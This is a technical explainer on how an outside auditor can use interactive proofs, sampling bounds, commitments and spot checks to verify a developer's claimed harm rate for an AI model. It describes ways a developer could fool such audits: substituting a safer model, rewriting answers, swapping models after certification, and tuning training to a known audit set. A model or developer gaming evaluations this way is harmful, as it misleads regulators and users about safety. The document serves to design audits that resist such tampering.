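# Information-theoretic and computational guarantees when an auditor verifies an AI developer's evaluation claims

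## The audit and the two kinds of guarantee

An evaluation claim is a numerical statement about how an AI model behaves, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the share of its answers that are harmful. The model's developer usually produces the number and benefits if it looks good, since regulators and customers may want to see it before the model goes on sale. An outside auditor therefore has to check it. The auditor tends to have less computing power than the developer and fewer people to grade answers. It often also has no access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), which developers tend to guard as trade secrets.

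Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since about 1985, mostly without AI in mind. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, applies this setup to machine learning, with the company that trained a model as the prover and its client as the verifier. In an audit, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

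An information-theoretic, or unconditional, guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. A computational guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, and it depends on the unproved conjecture that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Under either kind of guarantee, a false claim may still pass with a small probability.

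### The 3% claim

Suppose a developer claims that 3% of its model's answers are harmful. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, give a precise form to claims of this sort. There is a distribution D of inputs (what users ask, say), a model M, and a scoring rule φ that assigns 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to any other. The true rate is the average score over inputs drawn from D:

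μ = E[φ(X, M(X))], with X drawn from D.

An evaluation is one run of the model on one input, plus the scoring of its answer. Scoring may need a human judge, so evaluations are often a more expensive part of an audit than collecting the inputs.

The harmful-answer rate is an average, and a method for checking one average can check much of what people want to know about a model. Accuracy is also a single average. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion that compares how often a model gives a favourable decision to two groups, can be computed from four such averages, and equalized odds, a stricter criterion, from eight. Comparing groups requires more samples when one of them is rare.

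Nobody knows μ exactly, including the developer, who has tested the model on a finite number of inputs. An audit that demanded exactly 3% would therefore fail honest developers all the time. In this example, the audit must accept a claim that is off by up to 1 percentage point and reject one that is off by more than 6. It must therefore accept any true rate from 2% to 4% and reject any above 9%. (A true rate more than 6 points below the claim would be negative.) The 5-point distance between the two limits is the tolerance gap, written g.

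If the rate is between 4% and 9%, the audit may accept or reject. The same is true below 2%, because the definition measures distance from the claim in both directions. An auditor concerned only with harm above 3% would accept those low rates too. A pass is therefore evidence only that the rate is at most 9%, three times the claimed 3%.

### Three things an auditor might want to know

"Is the claim true?" can mean at least three things here.

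The auditor may want to know the model's rate on a distribution of inputs. This is a statistical question, and the answer depends on the distribution. Prompts from real users may well give a different rate from prompts produced by a generator program. The certificate in Couteau and colleagues' framework applies to a fixed distribution, model and scoring rule, so the auditor has to start again if the developer updates the model.

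A different worry is whether the developer ran the model as it said it did. An auditor without access to the model sends prompts to the developer and gets answers back. The developer could pass the prompts to a more cautious model, or have its staff rewrite the worst answers. Cryptographic proofs of computation address this problem by showing that a particular model, whose weights stay secret, produced these answers from these prompts.

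Finally, the public may not get the model that the auditor examined. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. After passing its audit, the company could switch to another model. The standard remedy is for the company to publish a kind of digital seal on the audited model and attach to each later decision a proof that the sealed model produced it.

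An answer to one of these questions may be worthless as an answer to another. Luck and colleagues trained models that passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. In these attacks, the developer had seen the audit data beforehand and built its training data around it. The proof correctly established the score on the audit inputs, but not the rate on the distribution. The protocols of Couteau and colleagues do address the rate on the distribution, but they assume that the model stays fixed, so their guarantee doesn't cover a developer that can alter the model after learning the audit set.

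### Completeness, soundness and repetition

An audit protocol is a set of rules that the developer and the auditor follow, after which the auditor accepts or rejects the developer's claim. Two properties determine whether a protocol is good.

Completeness means that a true claim passes with high probability when the developer supports it honestly. If the model's true rate is 3.5%, a developer that follows the rules should get its certificate.

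Soundness means that the auditor rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. If the true rate is 10%, the developer should almost never get the certificate, however cleverly it lies.

The soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes, and the completeness error is the probability that an honest developer with a true claim fails. Couteau and colleagues allow up to 1/3 for each. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017) allows no completeness error and a soundness error of up to 1/2. Repetition shrinks these errors quickly, so the exact limits hardly matter.

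A standard example from outside AI shows how. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. The prover has such a relabelling and wants to convince the verifier that it exists, without showing it. In each round:

1. The prover picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result, H.
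2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two original graphs.
3. The prover must send a relabelling that turns the chosen graph into H.

If the graphs are isomorphic, an honest prover can always do this, since H matches both of them. If they are not, H matches at most one, and the coin flip selects a graph that H does not match at least half the time. The prover then needs a relabelling that does not exist, so no amount of computing power will help. After 20 rounds, each with a fresh H, a false claim passes with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

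If honest provers also fail sometimes, a single rejection is only weak evidence against the claim, so the auditor runs the whole protocol many times and takes the majority result. For a claim about a rate, each run needs newly drawn inputs, because repeating the protocol on an unrepresentative sample doesn't correct the sampling error.

### Sampling error

Any audit that estimates a rate from a sample can go wrong by bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the bad luck. Draw m inputs independently from D, score the model's answers, and let p be the fraction that are harmful. Then for any margin t,

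Pr[ |p − μ| > t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

To keep the right-hand side below a chosen error δ, the auditor needs m of at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²). Couteau and colleagues set the margin t at a quarter of the tolerance gap, and keep the rest of the gap for detecting a developer that misreports its results on the sample. This gives

m = ⌈8·ln(2/δ)/g²⌉.

In the running example, g is 0.05, so the margin is 1.25 percentage points. For δ = 5%, the formula gives 8 × 3.689 / 0.0025, or 11,805 inputs after rounding up. The harmful fraction in a sample of that size lies within 1.25 points of the true rate with at least 95% probability.

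Greater precision increases the required sample far more than greater confidence does. Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the sample, whereas cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 60%. The sample size does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Hoeffding's inequality also does not account for the low rate. Scores that are nearly all zeros vary less than scores split evenly between zero and one, so at 3% the bound is somewhat conservative, and a sharper inequality would allow a smaller sample.

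The inequality also gives a number of repeated runs sufficient to reach a target error rate. If each run of a protocol errs with probability at most 1/3, the majority verdict over k independent runs is wrong only when the share of errors exceeds its expected value by at least 1/6. A one-sided form of the inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−k/18), so 83 runs bring the error below 1%.

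This argument uses no hardness assumption. If the developer fixed its model before the auditor drew the inputs, and the inputs are independent draws from D, the developer cannot influence the sampling error, however much computing power it has. Cryptography does not reduce the sampling error either. Even with a flawless proof that the model gave harmful answers to exactly 3% of 11,805 prompts, there is up to a 5% chance that a sample of that size gives a rate more than 1.25 points from the true one. Couteau and colleagues do find that the auditor can save work by having the developer perform most of the evaluations and checking a few.

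### Zero knowledge and commitments

Soundness protects the auditor, but the developer wants protection too, because the evidence might reveal the model's weights. A protocol is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In an audit, the auditor would learn that the developer reported the model's score on the test prompts correctly, and nothing else about the weights.

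"Learns nothing" is usually defined using a simulator, an efficient program that produces transcripts of the conversation without the prover's help. If its transcripts match the real ones, the verifier gained nothing from taking part, because it could have written the conversation alone. The simulator for the graph protocol tosses the verifier's coin first, shuffles whichever graph the coin picked, and calls the result H. The prover generates the same items in a different order, but the real and simulated transcripts have exactly the same distribution. If the verifier chooses its challenges strategically instead of by coin toss, the simulator guesses the challenge and starts again if the guess was wrong, which takes two attempts on average.

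Cryptographers distinguish three grades of zero knowledge. In perfect zero knowledge, the real and simulated transcripts have identical distributions. In statistical zero knowledge, the distributions differ by a negligible amount, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. In computational zero knowledge, the distributions may differ greatly, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Only the first two grades keep the secret from a verifier with unlimited computing power.

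The digital seal in the insurance example is a commitment, a message that fixes a value without revealing it. The developer feeds the value and some random bits into a public algorithm and publishes the output. Later it can open the commitment by revealing the value and the random bits. A commitment is hiding if the published output reveals nothing about the value, and binding if the developer cannot open it to two different values. A developer that publishes a commitment to its weights before the auditor picks the prompts cannot later claim that it committed to different weights.

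Goldwasser and colleagues use a colouring puzzle to show how commitments can be used to build a proof. The prover claims that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover swaps the colours around at random and sends the verifier a commitment to the colour of every point. The verifier picks one line, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. If the claim is true, the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must join two points of the same colour, and the verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of lines. With 1,000 lines, the chance that a false claim passes 20,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. Soundness depends on binding, which stops the prover from changing a colour after the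 verifier picks a line, and secrecy depends on hiding, which keeps the unopened colours from the verifier.

### Proofs and arguments

People use "proof" loosely in this field. In the strict sense, proofs and arguments have the same soundness condition, but the condition covers different provers for each. Here x is the statement, |x| is its length, and ε is the permitted error.

- In a proof, for every prover strategy and every false x, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε(|x|).
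- In an argument, for every efficient prover strategy there is a length N such that, for every false x at least that long, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε(|x|).

"Efficient" means the number of computing steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the statement. The graph protocol above is a proof. The colouring protocol is a proof if its commitments are binding against everyone, and an argument if a prover with enough computing power could open a commitment to two different values.

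Bellare, Jakobsson and Yung (1997) explain in *Round-Optimal Zero-Knowledge Arguments Based on Any One-way Function* why the second definition needs the length N. For any single false statement, the hard problem behind the argument has a fixed size, and some efficient program will solve a problem of that size and fool the verifier. One can reasonably require only that any given cheating program eventually fails as the problems get bigger. Alternatively, the size of the hard problem can be measured by a separate number, the security parameter, which designers can raise without changing the statement. Bellare and colleagues think this version is probably better for designing protocols.

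Repetition is also less dependable for arguments. Running a proof k times, in sequence or in parallel, reduces its error exponentially. For an argument, Goldreich warns that parallel runs do not always reduce the error. Bellare and colleagues point out that even sequential runs can reduce it only so far, because a cheater can always try to solve the underlying problem. If the cheater has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the commitment scheme, a thousand repetitions will not reduce the error below one in a billion.

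Anyone who built an argument that needs no unproved assumption would either have built a proof or settled a famous open question. Goldreich shows that the existence of any argument that is not a proof would imply that there are problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory that no circuits of polynomial size can solve. Most researchers believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

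Audits of secret models usually need one more property, which Luck and colleagues list as knowledge soundness. This means that a prover that convinces the verifier must possess the evidence. The proof must show that the developer has weights that would score well, rather than only that such weights exist.

### What "unconditional" does and does not mean

An unconditional guarantee still allows some wrong certificates. Suppose 200 developers apply, half with true rates between 2% and 4% and half with true rates above 9%, and both error probabilities are at the permitted maximum of 1/3. About 67 of the good models and 33 of the bad ones pass, so a third of the certificates are wrong. With both errors at 1%, the proportion falls to one in a hundred. The proportion also depends on who applies, so a soundness error of 1% is not the same as a 1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. "Unconditional"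 means only that the guarantee doesn't rely on computational hardness. It still depends on other conditions, such as independent inputs, a model that stays fixed and a settled rule for what counts as harmful.

The definition allows a cheating developer unlimited computing power, but honest parties do not need it. In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, the honest developer performs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, with the same kind of access to inputs and the model as the auditor has, while a cheating developer may have unbounded computing power and know how the model behaves on every input. Goldreich explains that the honest prover's strategy matters only for completeness, and cheating strategies matter only for soundness. Assuming such a powerful cheater therefore adds no work for the honest developer, and the auditor does not have to guess how much computing the developer can buy.

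Soundness and secrecy can each be unconditional or computational, which makes four combinations. The table follows the classification by Bellare and colleagues. Its examples concern NP statements, which have short evidence that anyone can check quickly. One such statement is "This committed model gives harmful answers to 3% of these prompts", provided a program scores the answers. The evidence is the model's weights and the random bits that open the commitment.

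| | Secrecy against any verifier | Secrecy against efficient verifiers only |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness against any prover (proof) | Possible for some special problems, including graph isomorphism; probably not for all NP statements | Possible for all NP statements, for example by the colouring protocol |
| Soundness against efficient provers only (argument) | Possible for all NP statements, for example with commitments based on discrete logarithms | Possible for all NP statements with standard commitments; the weakest combination |

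The discrete logarithm in the lower left cell is a number theory problem that, like factoring, appears to be hard for ordinary computers. The same protocol can produce either cell in the lower row, depending on which commitment scheme it uses, so a developer's choice of scheme may decide whose protection is unconditional.

The phrase "zero-knowledge proof" can refer to more than one cell. *Lecture 12* (Block, 2026), a set of notes from a cryptography course, counts roughly 24 notions with that name when verifiers that follow the rules are distinguished from those that do not. According to Block, people usually mean at least computational soundness and computational secrecy against a verifier that follows the rules. If a developer says that a "zero-knowledge proof" backs the 3% claim, an auditor should therefore assume the lower right cell until the developer supplies the details.

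## Checking a claimed score with few evaluations

An auditor with access to the model could check the 3% claim without help by drawing prompts at random and scoring the answers itself. It could allow a sampling error of 2.5 percentage points, half of the 5-point tolerance gap. For an error probability of at most 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(2/0.025)/(2 × 0.025²), or 3,506 evaluations. If a human judge takes five minutes per answer, that is about 290 hours of work.

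The protocols of Couteau and colleagues shift most of this work to the developer, and the auditor repeats only a small, random part of it. All of the protocols are proofs in the strict sense. Couteau and colleagues give the work required as orders of magnitude. The figures below for the 3% claim come from applying their formulas and standard sampling bounds to its numbers.

### Spot checking

The simplest protocol has four steps:

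1. The auditor draws m prompts at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports every score.
3. The auditor averages the reported scores and rejects if the average is more than 2.25 points away from the claimed 3%.
4. Otherwise, the auditor picks a few of the prompts at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects if any score differs from the one the developer reported.

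The cutoff in step 3 is the 1 point by which a claim may be off plus 1.25 points (a quarter of the gap) for sampling error. Lowering the maximum chance of a larger sampling error from 5% to 2.5% raises the required sample from 11,805 prompts to 14,023.

An honest developer whose model has a true rate of 4% passes with probability at least 97.5%. The auditor's scores always match the reported ones, so the developer fails only if chance pushes the sample average above 5.25%.

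Suppose the true rate is above 9%. Barring the same kind of bad luck, more than 7.75% of the answers in the sample are harmful, or at least 1,087. To pass step 3, the developer can report at most 5.25% as harmful, or 736. It therefore has to report at least 351 harmful answers as harmless, or 2.5% of the list. Each random check finds a false score with probability at least 2.5%, so the probability that q checks find none is at most (1 − 0.025)^q. This falls below 5% at 119 checks, which take the auditor's judge about ten hours at five minutes each.

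The developer has to report all its scores before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could report true scores for those prompts and false ones for the rest. The auditor chooses which positions to check after the list arrives, and every position is equally likely to be chosen. The developer therefore gains no advantage from knowing how the model behaves on every possible prompt, or from choosing where in the list to put the false scores.

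The argument assumes that both parties evaluate the same model, fixed beforehand, and score its answers the same way. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because Couteau and colleagues treat the model as a function. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random meets this assumption only if the parties treat the random seed as part of the prompt.

### How much the auditor saves

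The 14,023 and 119 evaluations together are about four times as many as the auditor would have needed alone. Spot checking increases the total work but moves nearly all of it to the developer. The increase comes from the tighter margin for sampling error, since halving the margin quadruples the required sample.

The parties can choose a larger sample, which reduces sampling error. A dishonest developer then has to falsify a larger share of its scores, so the auditor needs fewer checks to find a false one.

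| Allowance for sampling error | Developer's evaluations | Smallest share of false scores | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 points | 56,090 | 3.75% | 79 |
| 1.25 points | 14,023 | 2.5% | 119 |
| 1.875 points | 6,233 | 1.25% | 239 |

With an allowance of 2.5 points, a single false score may let a bad model pass, and the auditor would have to re-score all 3,506 prompts to be sure of finding it. However large the sample, the auditor needs at least 59 checks, because the developer never needs to falsify much more than 5% of its scores.

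The comparison between 119 and 3,506 makes spot checking look better than it is, partly because the error probabilities differ. An auditor working alone passes a bad model with probability at most 2.5%, whereas spot checking adds a 5% chance of missing every false score to the 2.5% chance of a misleading sample. Limiting spot checking's total to 2.5% takes 16,241 evaluations by the developer and 174 by the auditor.

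The more important reason is that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative at low rates, so it overstates how many answers the lone auditor must score. By a tighter calculation, an auditor that scores 400 answers and accepts if at most 24 are harmful can distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 4% of the time from one that does so 9% of the time, with an error probability of about 2% in either case. The same calculation reduces the number of spot checks to about 70, so the saving in the running example is closer to sixfold than thirtyfold.

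The developer's help saves the auditor more work as the gap g shrinks. A lone auditor's work grows in proportion to 1/g², while the number of checks needed with the developer's help grows in proportion to 1/g, so cutting the gap to a tenth multiplies the lone auditor's work by 100 but the number of checks by only 10. An auditor therefore has much more to gain from the help when it needs to tell 3% from 3.5% than when it only needs to tell 4% from 9%, where it may prefer to do all the scoring itself.

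### Sending a total instead of a list

In spot checking, the developer sends one score per prompt. Couteau and colleagues' main protocol, sample-and-verify, has the developer send only the total of the scores. They first describe it for a fixed list of n prompts, each with a score of 0 or 1 that either party can find by running one evaluation. The number of ones in a list of such scores is its Hamming weight.

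The auditor first sends a recipe, about log n bits long, that picks m positions from the list. The positions are pairwise independent, meaning that any two behave like independent draws, although larger groups may not. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, so the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only pairwise independence but gives a weaker bound. The sample size becomes 4/(δg²), or 64,000 in the running example.

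The developer scores the chosen prompts and reports how many answers were harmful. The auditor compares this total with the claim, as in step 3 of spot checking. The parties then run a second protocol on the sample to check that the total is roughly right. An honest developer has kept its scores, so it makes no further evaluations.

The auditor can check the total by binary splitting, which Couteau and colleagues adapt from a 2024 protocol by Aaronson, Gur, Rajgopal and Rothblum. The auditor secretly picks one position in the sample at random. The developer cuts the sample in half and sends a total for each half. The auditor checks that the two totals add up to the previous total, and that neither is negative or larger than the number of prompts in its half. It then tells the developer which half contains the secret position, and the developer splits that half again. With 14,023 prompts,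 at most 14 splits lead to a single prompt with a claimed score of 0 or 1. The auditor evaluates that prompt and compares the result with the claimed score.

The developer commits to both totals before it learns which half the auditor will check next. This commitment needs no cryptography because the auditor already has the totals, so the developer cannot change them.

An example with eight prompts shows why lying is risky. Suppose three answers are harmful, two in the left half and one in the right, but the developer claims a total of one. The claim is too low by two, or 0.25 per prompt. If the developer claims one for the left half and zero for the right, each half is too low by one over four prompts, which is also 0.25 per prompt. If it claims zero for the left and one for the right, the claim for the right half is correct, but the left half is too low by two over four prompts, or 0.5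 per prompt. However the developer splits the claim, the average error over the auditor's random choice of half is 0.25 per prompt.

In general, let c(I) be the claimed total for a block I of |I| prompts, and let e(I) be the claimed total minus the true one. If the claims for the two halves I₀ and I₁ add up to c(I), then e(I) = e(I₀) + e(I₁). The secret position lies in half I_b with probability |I_b|/|I|, so the expected error per prompt after one split is

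(|I₀|/|I|)·(e(I₀)/|I₀|) + (|I₁|/|I|)·(e(I₁)/|I₁|) = e(I)/|I|.

The expected error per prompt therefore stays the same all the way down. At the last step it is the expected value of a − v, where a is the claimed score of the prompt and v is the true one. Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average, but they cannot cancel in the average of |a − v|, so

E|a − v| ≥ |claimed mean − true mean of the sample|.

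Since both scores are 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the probability of a mismatch. If the halves fail to add up at any point, the auditor rejects immediately, which only makes detection more likely. Without the limits on each total, the developer in the example could claim a score of −1 for one harmful answer and concentrate the whole error of two in a single prompt. The auditor would then find it one time in eight instead of one in four.

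If the claimed total is wrong by 2.5% of the sample size, the auditor finds a mismatch on each descent with probability at least 2.5%. The auditor needs 119 descents for a 95% chance of detecting the error. Each descent takes one evaluation, so the number of evaluations is the same as in spot checking.

The table gives the costs up to constants and logarithmic factors. Communication leaves out the cost of describing or sending the prompts.

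| | Auditor's evaluations | Developer's evaluations | Communication | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 1/g² | none | none | none |
| Spot checking | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g² | 1 |
| Sample-and-verify, one round | 1/g^(4/3) | 1/g² | 1/g^(4/3) | 1 |
| Sample-and-verify, many rounds | 1/g | 1/g² | 1/g | log(1/g) |

In the one-round version, the developer arranges the sample in rows and reports a total for each row, and the auditor checks some of the rows.

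For the 3% claim, splitting saves no communication. The full list of 14,023 scores takes up less than two kilobytes, while sending both totals at every split of 119 descents takes about 22,000 bits, or 2.75 kilobytes. With a gap of half a point, the list grows to 1.4 million bits and the descents to about half a million, so splitting does reduce communication, but the saving is hardly noticeable on a modern network. Couteau and colleagues call the saving minor when the auditor has to send the prompts anyway. It matters more in theory, when a program generates the prompts from a short seed and the list of scores would be the longest message. Splitting also suits audits in which the two parties' judges sometimes disagree.

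### Lower limits on the work

Couteau and colleagues prove that another protocol could reduce the number of evaluations by at most a constant factor. The auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the auditor and the honest developer together need at least on the order of 1/g².

A simple way to cheat gives a lower bound on the number of evaluations the auditor needs. The argument starts with a list of scores that the audit must accept, with a claimed rate of 1/2 and a true rate at the upper edge of what is allowed. Changing zeros to ones at random positions, for a fraction 3g/2 of the whole list, makes the rate so high that the audit must reject. The cheating developer behaves exactly as an honest one would with the original list, so the auditor sees a difference only if it evaluates a changed position. At least a quarter of the original scores are zeros, so each evaluation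 hits a change with probability at most (3g/2)/(1/4) = 6g. The auditor must accept the original list with probability at least 2/3 and the altered one with probability at most 1/3, so its Q evaluations must hit a change with probability at least 1/3. Therefore 6gQ ≥ 1/3, which gives Q ≥ 1/(18g).

For g = 0.05, this formula requires only two evaluations, because it allows error probabilities of 1/3 and is meant to show how the required number grows. The same argument gives a larger minimum with the numbers of the running example. If a model gives harmful answers 4% of the time and a further 5% of its answers are made harmful at random, each of the auditor's evaluations reveals a change with probability of about 5/96. If honest developers must pass 97.5% of the time and bad models at most 7.5% of the time, the auditor needs at least 48 evaluations under any protocol, compared with the 119 that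 spot checking uses.

A cheating developer in this argument needs a second, better model whose scores it can report as the first model's, but it doesn't need much computing power. Restricting the developer to efficient strategies would therefore not lower the limit, as long as the auditor can learn about the model only by evaluating it.

The lower bound on the developer's and auditor's combined evaluations comes from replacing both parties with a single tester, who makes all the evaluations that the honest developer and the auditor would make and reaches the same verdict. These evaluations must therefore be enough to tell an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one without any help. Couteau and colleagues take two rates that differ by 3g/2, both well away from 0 and 1. Each evaluation contributes only on the order of g² to the relative entropy between the two cases, a standard measure of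 how different two distributions are, so q evaluations contribute on the order of qg². By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any event, is at most on the order of g√q. The tester's acceptance probabilities in the two cases differ by at least 1/3, so g√q must be at least some positive constant, and q must be at least on the order of 1/g².

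A developer therefore cannot avoid its 1/g² evaluations by designing a better protocol, unless the auditor takes them over.

### Why honest developers sometimes fail

A spot check can fail an honest developer when the sample happens to be unrepresentative. Couteau and colleagues prove that some such risk is unavoidable if both parties read only a small part of the list. A protocol has perfect completeness if an honest developer with a true claim always passes. For claimed rates away from 0 and 1, perfect completeness requires the two parties together to evaluate a constant fraction of all n prompts.

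To see why, suppose the claim concerns a fixed list of a million prompts, and the audit must always accept a model that gives harmful answers to at most 4% of them. Consider a model that gives a harmful answer to every prompt. The audit must reject it at least some of the time, even if the developer follows the honest strategy. Suppose that in one run where the audit rejects it, the two parties evaluated at most 40,000 prompts. All the answers they saw were harmful. But a model with a 4% rate gives 40,000 harmful answers, so some model with that rate would have given the same answers to every prompt they evaluated. With the same random choices, the run would have gone the same way, and the audit would have rejected a model that it must always accept.

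Couteau and colleagues note that protocols with perfect completeness exist for this problem, though they require the honest prover to read the entire list. That may be acceptable for a public benchmark of a few thousand questions, but there is no complete list of prompts from real users.

An auditor can soften the consequences of a failed check by looking at why the developer failed. When both parties score the same way, an honest developer never fails step 4 of spot checking, so a mismatch is evidence of a false report. An average outside the limits in step 3 may be bad luck, so a retry on a fresh sample seems reasonable. Unlimited retries would not be reasonable, because each one gives a bad model another chance of a lucky sample.

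### Where these protocols come from

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) proposed a related kind of audit in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. They considered a client who pays a company to train a model and wants to know whether the model is good. A cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as promised would not show this, because the training data may have been poor, and even flawless training can produce a bad model.

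Their framework is called PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from examples. A learner sees labelled examples and picks a prediction rule h from a fixed class H. The loss L(h) is the probability that the rule predicts a label wrongly. The verifier should accept h only if

L(h) ≤ (lowest loss of any rule in H) + ε.

The client can estimate the left-hand side with on the order of 1/ε² samples, just as a lone auditor estimates a harm rate. If some rule in the class is known to be perfect, this estimate is all the client needs. Learning can then take arbitrarily many times more samples than checking, because the number needed for learning grows with the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how rich it is, while the number needed for checking does not.

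Without that knowledge, the right-hand side is the hard part to check. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time may be excellent or poor, depending on how well the other rules do. Goldwasser and colleagues found one class for which a prover's help reduces the number of samples needed by a roughly quadratic factor, compared with estimating the lowest loss unaided. For another class, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, but the verifier needs only random examples. They also found a class for which verifying takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) later proved that verification needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples for classes of VC dimension d.

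Checking the 3% claim is an easier problem because the auditor compares the model with a number rather than with the best model anyone could have built. Couteau and colleagues' protocols would certify a true claim of 40% harmful answers as readily as one of 3%. In both lines of research, the prover does most of the data work, and the verifier uses a small amount of its own data to catch false reports.

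The direct predecessor of sample-and-verify is a protocol that Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum published in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2025). In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier reads a small part of an object and rejects objects that are far from having the claimed property. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson had already built one for Hamming weight, but its honest prover reads the whole list. In the 2025 protocol, the honest prover also reads only part of the list. It divides the list into blocks and estimates each block's total from a sample. The verifier picks a block at random, and the two repeat the process inside it until a single entry is left. To detect an error of ε, the verifier reads on the order of 1/ε entries and the honest prover on the order of 1/ε³, ignoring factors that depend on the length of the list.

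The cube arises because the prover draws new samples in every repetition. A sufficiently precise estimate of one block takes on the order of 1/ε² entries, and the parties repeat the whole procedure about 1/ε times to make detection likely. Amir and colleagues asked whether the cube could become a square, which they knew to be the best possible. Couteau and colleagues achieve this by drawing one sample at the start and proving statements only about that sample. The developer scores it once and reuses the scores in every repetition. With a gap of 5 points, changing 1/g³ to 1/g² reduces the bound by a factor of 20.

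Spot checking achieves the same reduction with a much simpler protocol, but the message is longer. Amir and colleagues use a spot check elsewhere in their paper to verify that a function never gives two inputs the same output. The verifier sends the prover a large random set of inputs, looks for repeated values among the reported outputs, and recomputes a few of those outputs. A prover can hide repeated values only by reporting false ones, and the verifier is likely to recompute at least one of those.

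## How the test data and disagreeing judges change the cost

The costs so far are for audits where prompts are easy to get and the developer and the auditor score every answer alike. But in many audits, someone has to collect prompts from real users, and two careful judges may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

### Prompts from real users

Couteau and colleagues distinguish two ways of obtaining prompts. In black-box sampling, each call returns an independent draw from D, and the caller can neither choose nor inspect the randomness used to produce it. Recording users' conversations with a chatbot comes close to this. In chosen-randomness sampling, a public program turns a string of random bits into a prompt, and either party may run it on any string.

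With black-box sampling, the developer's help reduces the number of answers the auditor scores but not the number of prompts it collects. In the running example, the auditor scores 119 answers, but it must first draw 14,023 prompts and send them all to the developer. For rates well away from 0 and 1, Couteau and colleagues prove that every protocol needs on the order of 1/g² fresh prompts.

The proof compares two situations with the same model and the same scoring rule. Suppose users send ordinary prompts, which the model always answers harmlessly, and risky prompts, which it always answers harmfully. The audit must accept the 3% claim in the first situation, where 4% of prompts are risky, and reject it in the second, where 14% are. The model answers each prompt the same way in both situations, so running it on more prompts does not reveal how often users send risky ones.

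The auditor may not be able to learn this from the developer's messages either. In the second situation, a dishonest developer can follow the strategy an honest developer would use in the first. If that strategy requires the developer to have its own prompts, the developer makes them up, with 4% of them risky. Then the auditor's only evidence about the true share of risky prompts is the s prompts it drew itself.

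The rest is a calculation. Everything the auditor sees comes from applying the same random procedure to its s draws, so the total variation distance between its views in the two situations is no larger than the distance between the draws. If both rates lie between α and 1 − α, the relative entropy between single draws is at most 4g²/(α(1 − α)). Relative entropy adds up over independent draws, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by g·√(2s/(α(1 − α))). An auditor that errs with probability at most e in each situation must accept with probabilities that differ by at least 1 − 2e. Therefore

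s ≥ α(1 − α)(1 − 2e)²/(2g²).

For the 3% claim and e = 5%, this formula requires only seven prompts, because its constants are crude and it compares rates that are 2g apart. The argument also works with any rate above 9% in place of 14%, and it shows that the auditor needs at least as many prompts as it takes to tell the two rates apart from the draws alone. Telling 4% from just over 9% with error probabilities of 5% takes about 260 draws, so every protocol needs at least about 260 prompts.

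The bound holds regardless of how many messages the parties exchange, how many answers they score, or how much data the developer has. Like the lower limit on the auditor's evaluations, it holds even against developers with little computing power.

The quadratic growth can disappear when the claimed rate is close to zero. Suppose the developer claims that its model gives no harmful answers, and the audit makes no allowance for error. The auditor can draw prompts, score the answers itself and reject the claim if it finds one harmful answer. It needs about 60 prompts to catch a rate above 5% with 95% probability, and this number grows only in proportion to 1/g. If the claimed rate is low but positive, such as 3%, the quadratic growth returns once the gap g is small compared with that rate.

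Whether a model never gives harmful answers does not depend on what users happen to ask, but its rate of harmful answers does, and can rise from 3% to 14% when users ask different things. Aaronson, Gur, Rajgopal and Rothblum study proofs for properties that do not depend on the distribution, where the unknown distribution determines only how far a function is from having the property. The lower bound does not apply to those proofs because the two situations it relies on differ only in the distribution.

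Verifying other properties of a distribution can take many more samples than verifying a rate. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) describes a line of work in which the verifier draws on the order of √k samples, where k is the number of possible values, and asks whether any interesting property can be verified with a constant number. The number of samples needed to check a rate depends only on the precision and confidence the auditor wants, not on k.

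### Prompts from a generator

A public prompt generator removes the need to collect 1/g² prompts. Let G be a program that turns R random bits into a prompt, and let f(x) be the score of the model's answer to prompt x. Each R-bit string r then has a score z(r) = f(G(r)), and the harm rate on generated prompts is the average of z over all 2^R strings. The protocols for lists apply directly because these scores form a fixed list, and the parties can look up any entry by running the generator and the model once.

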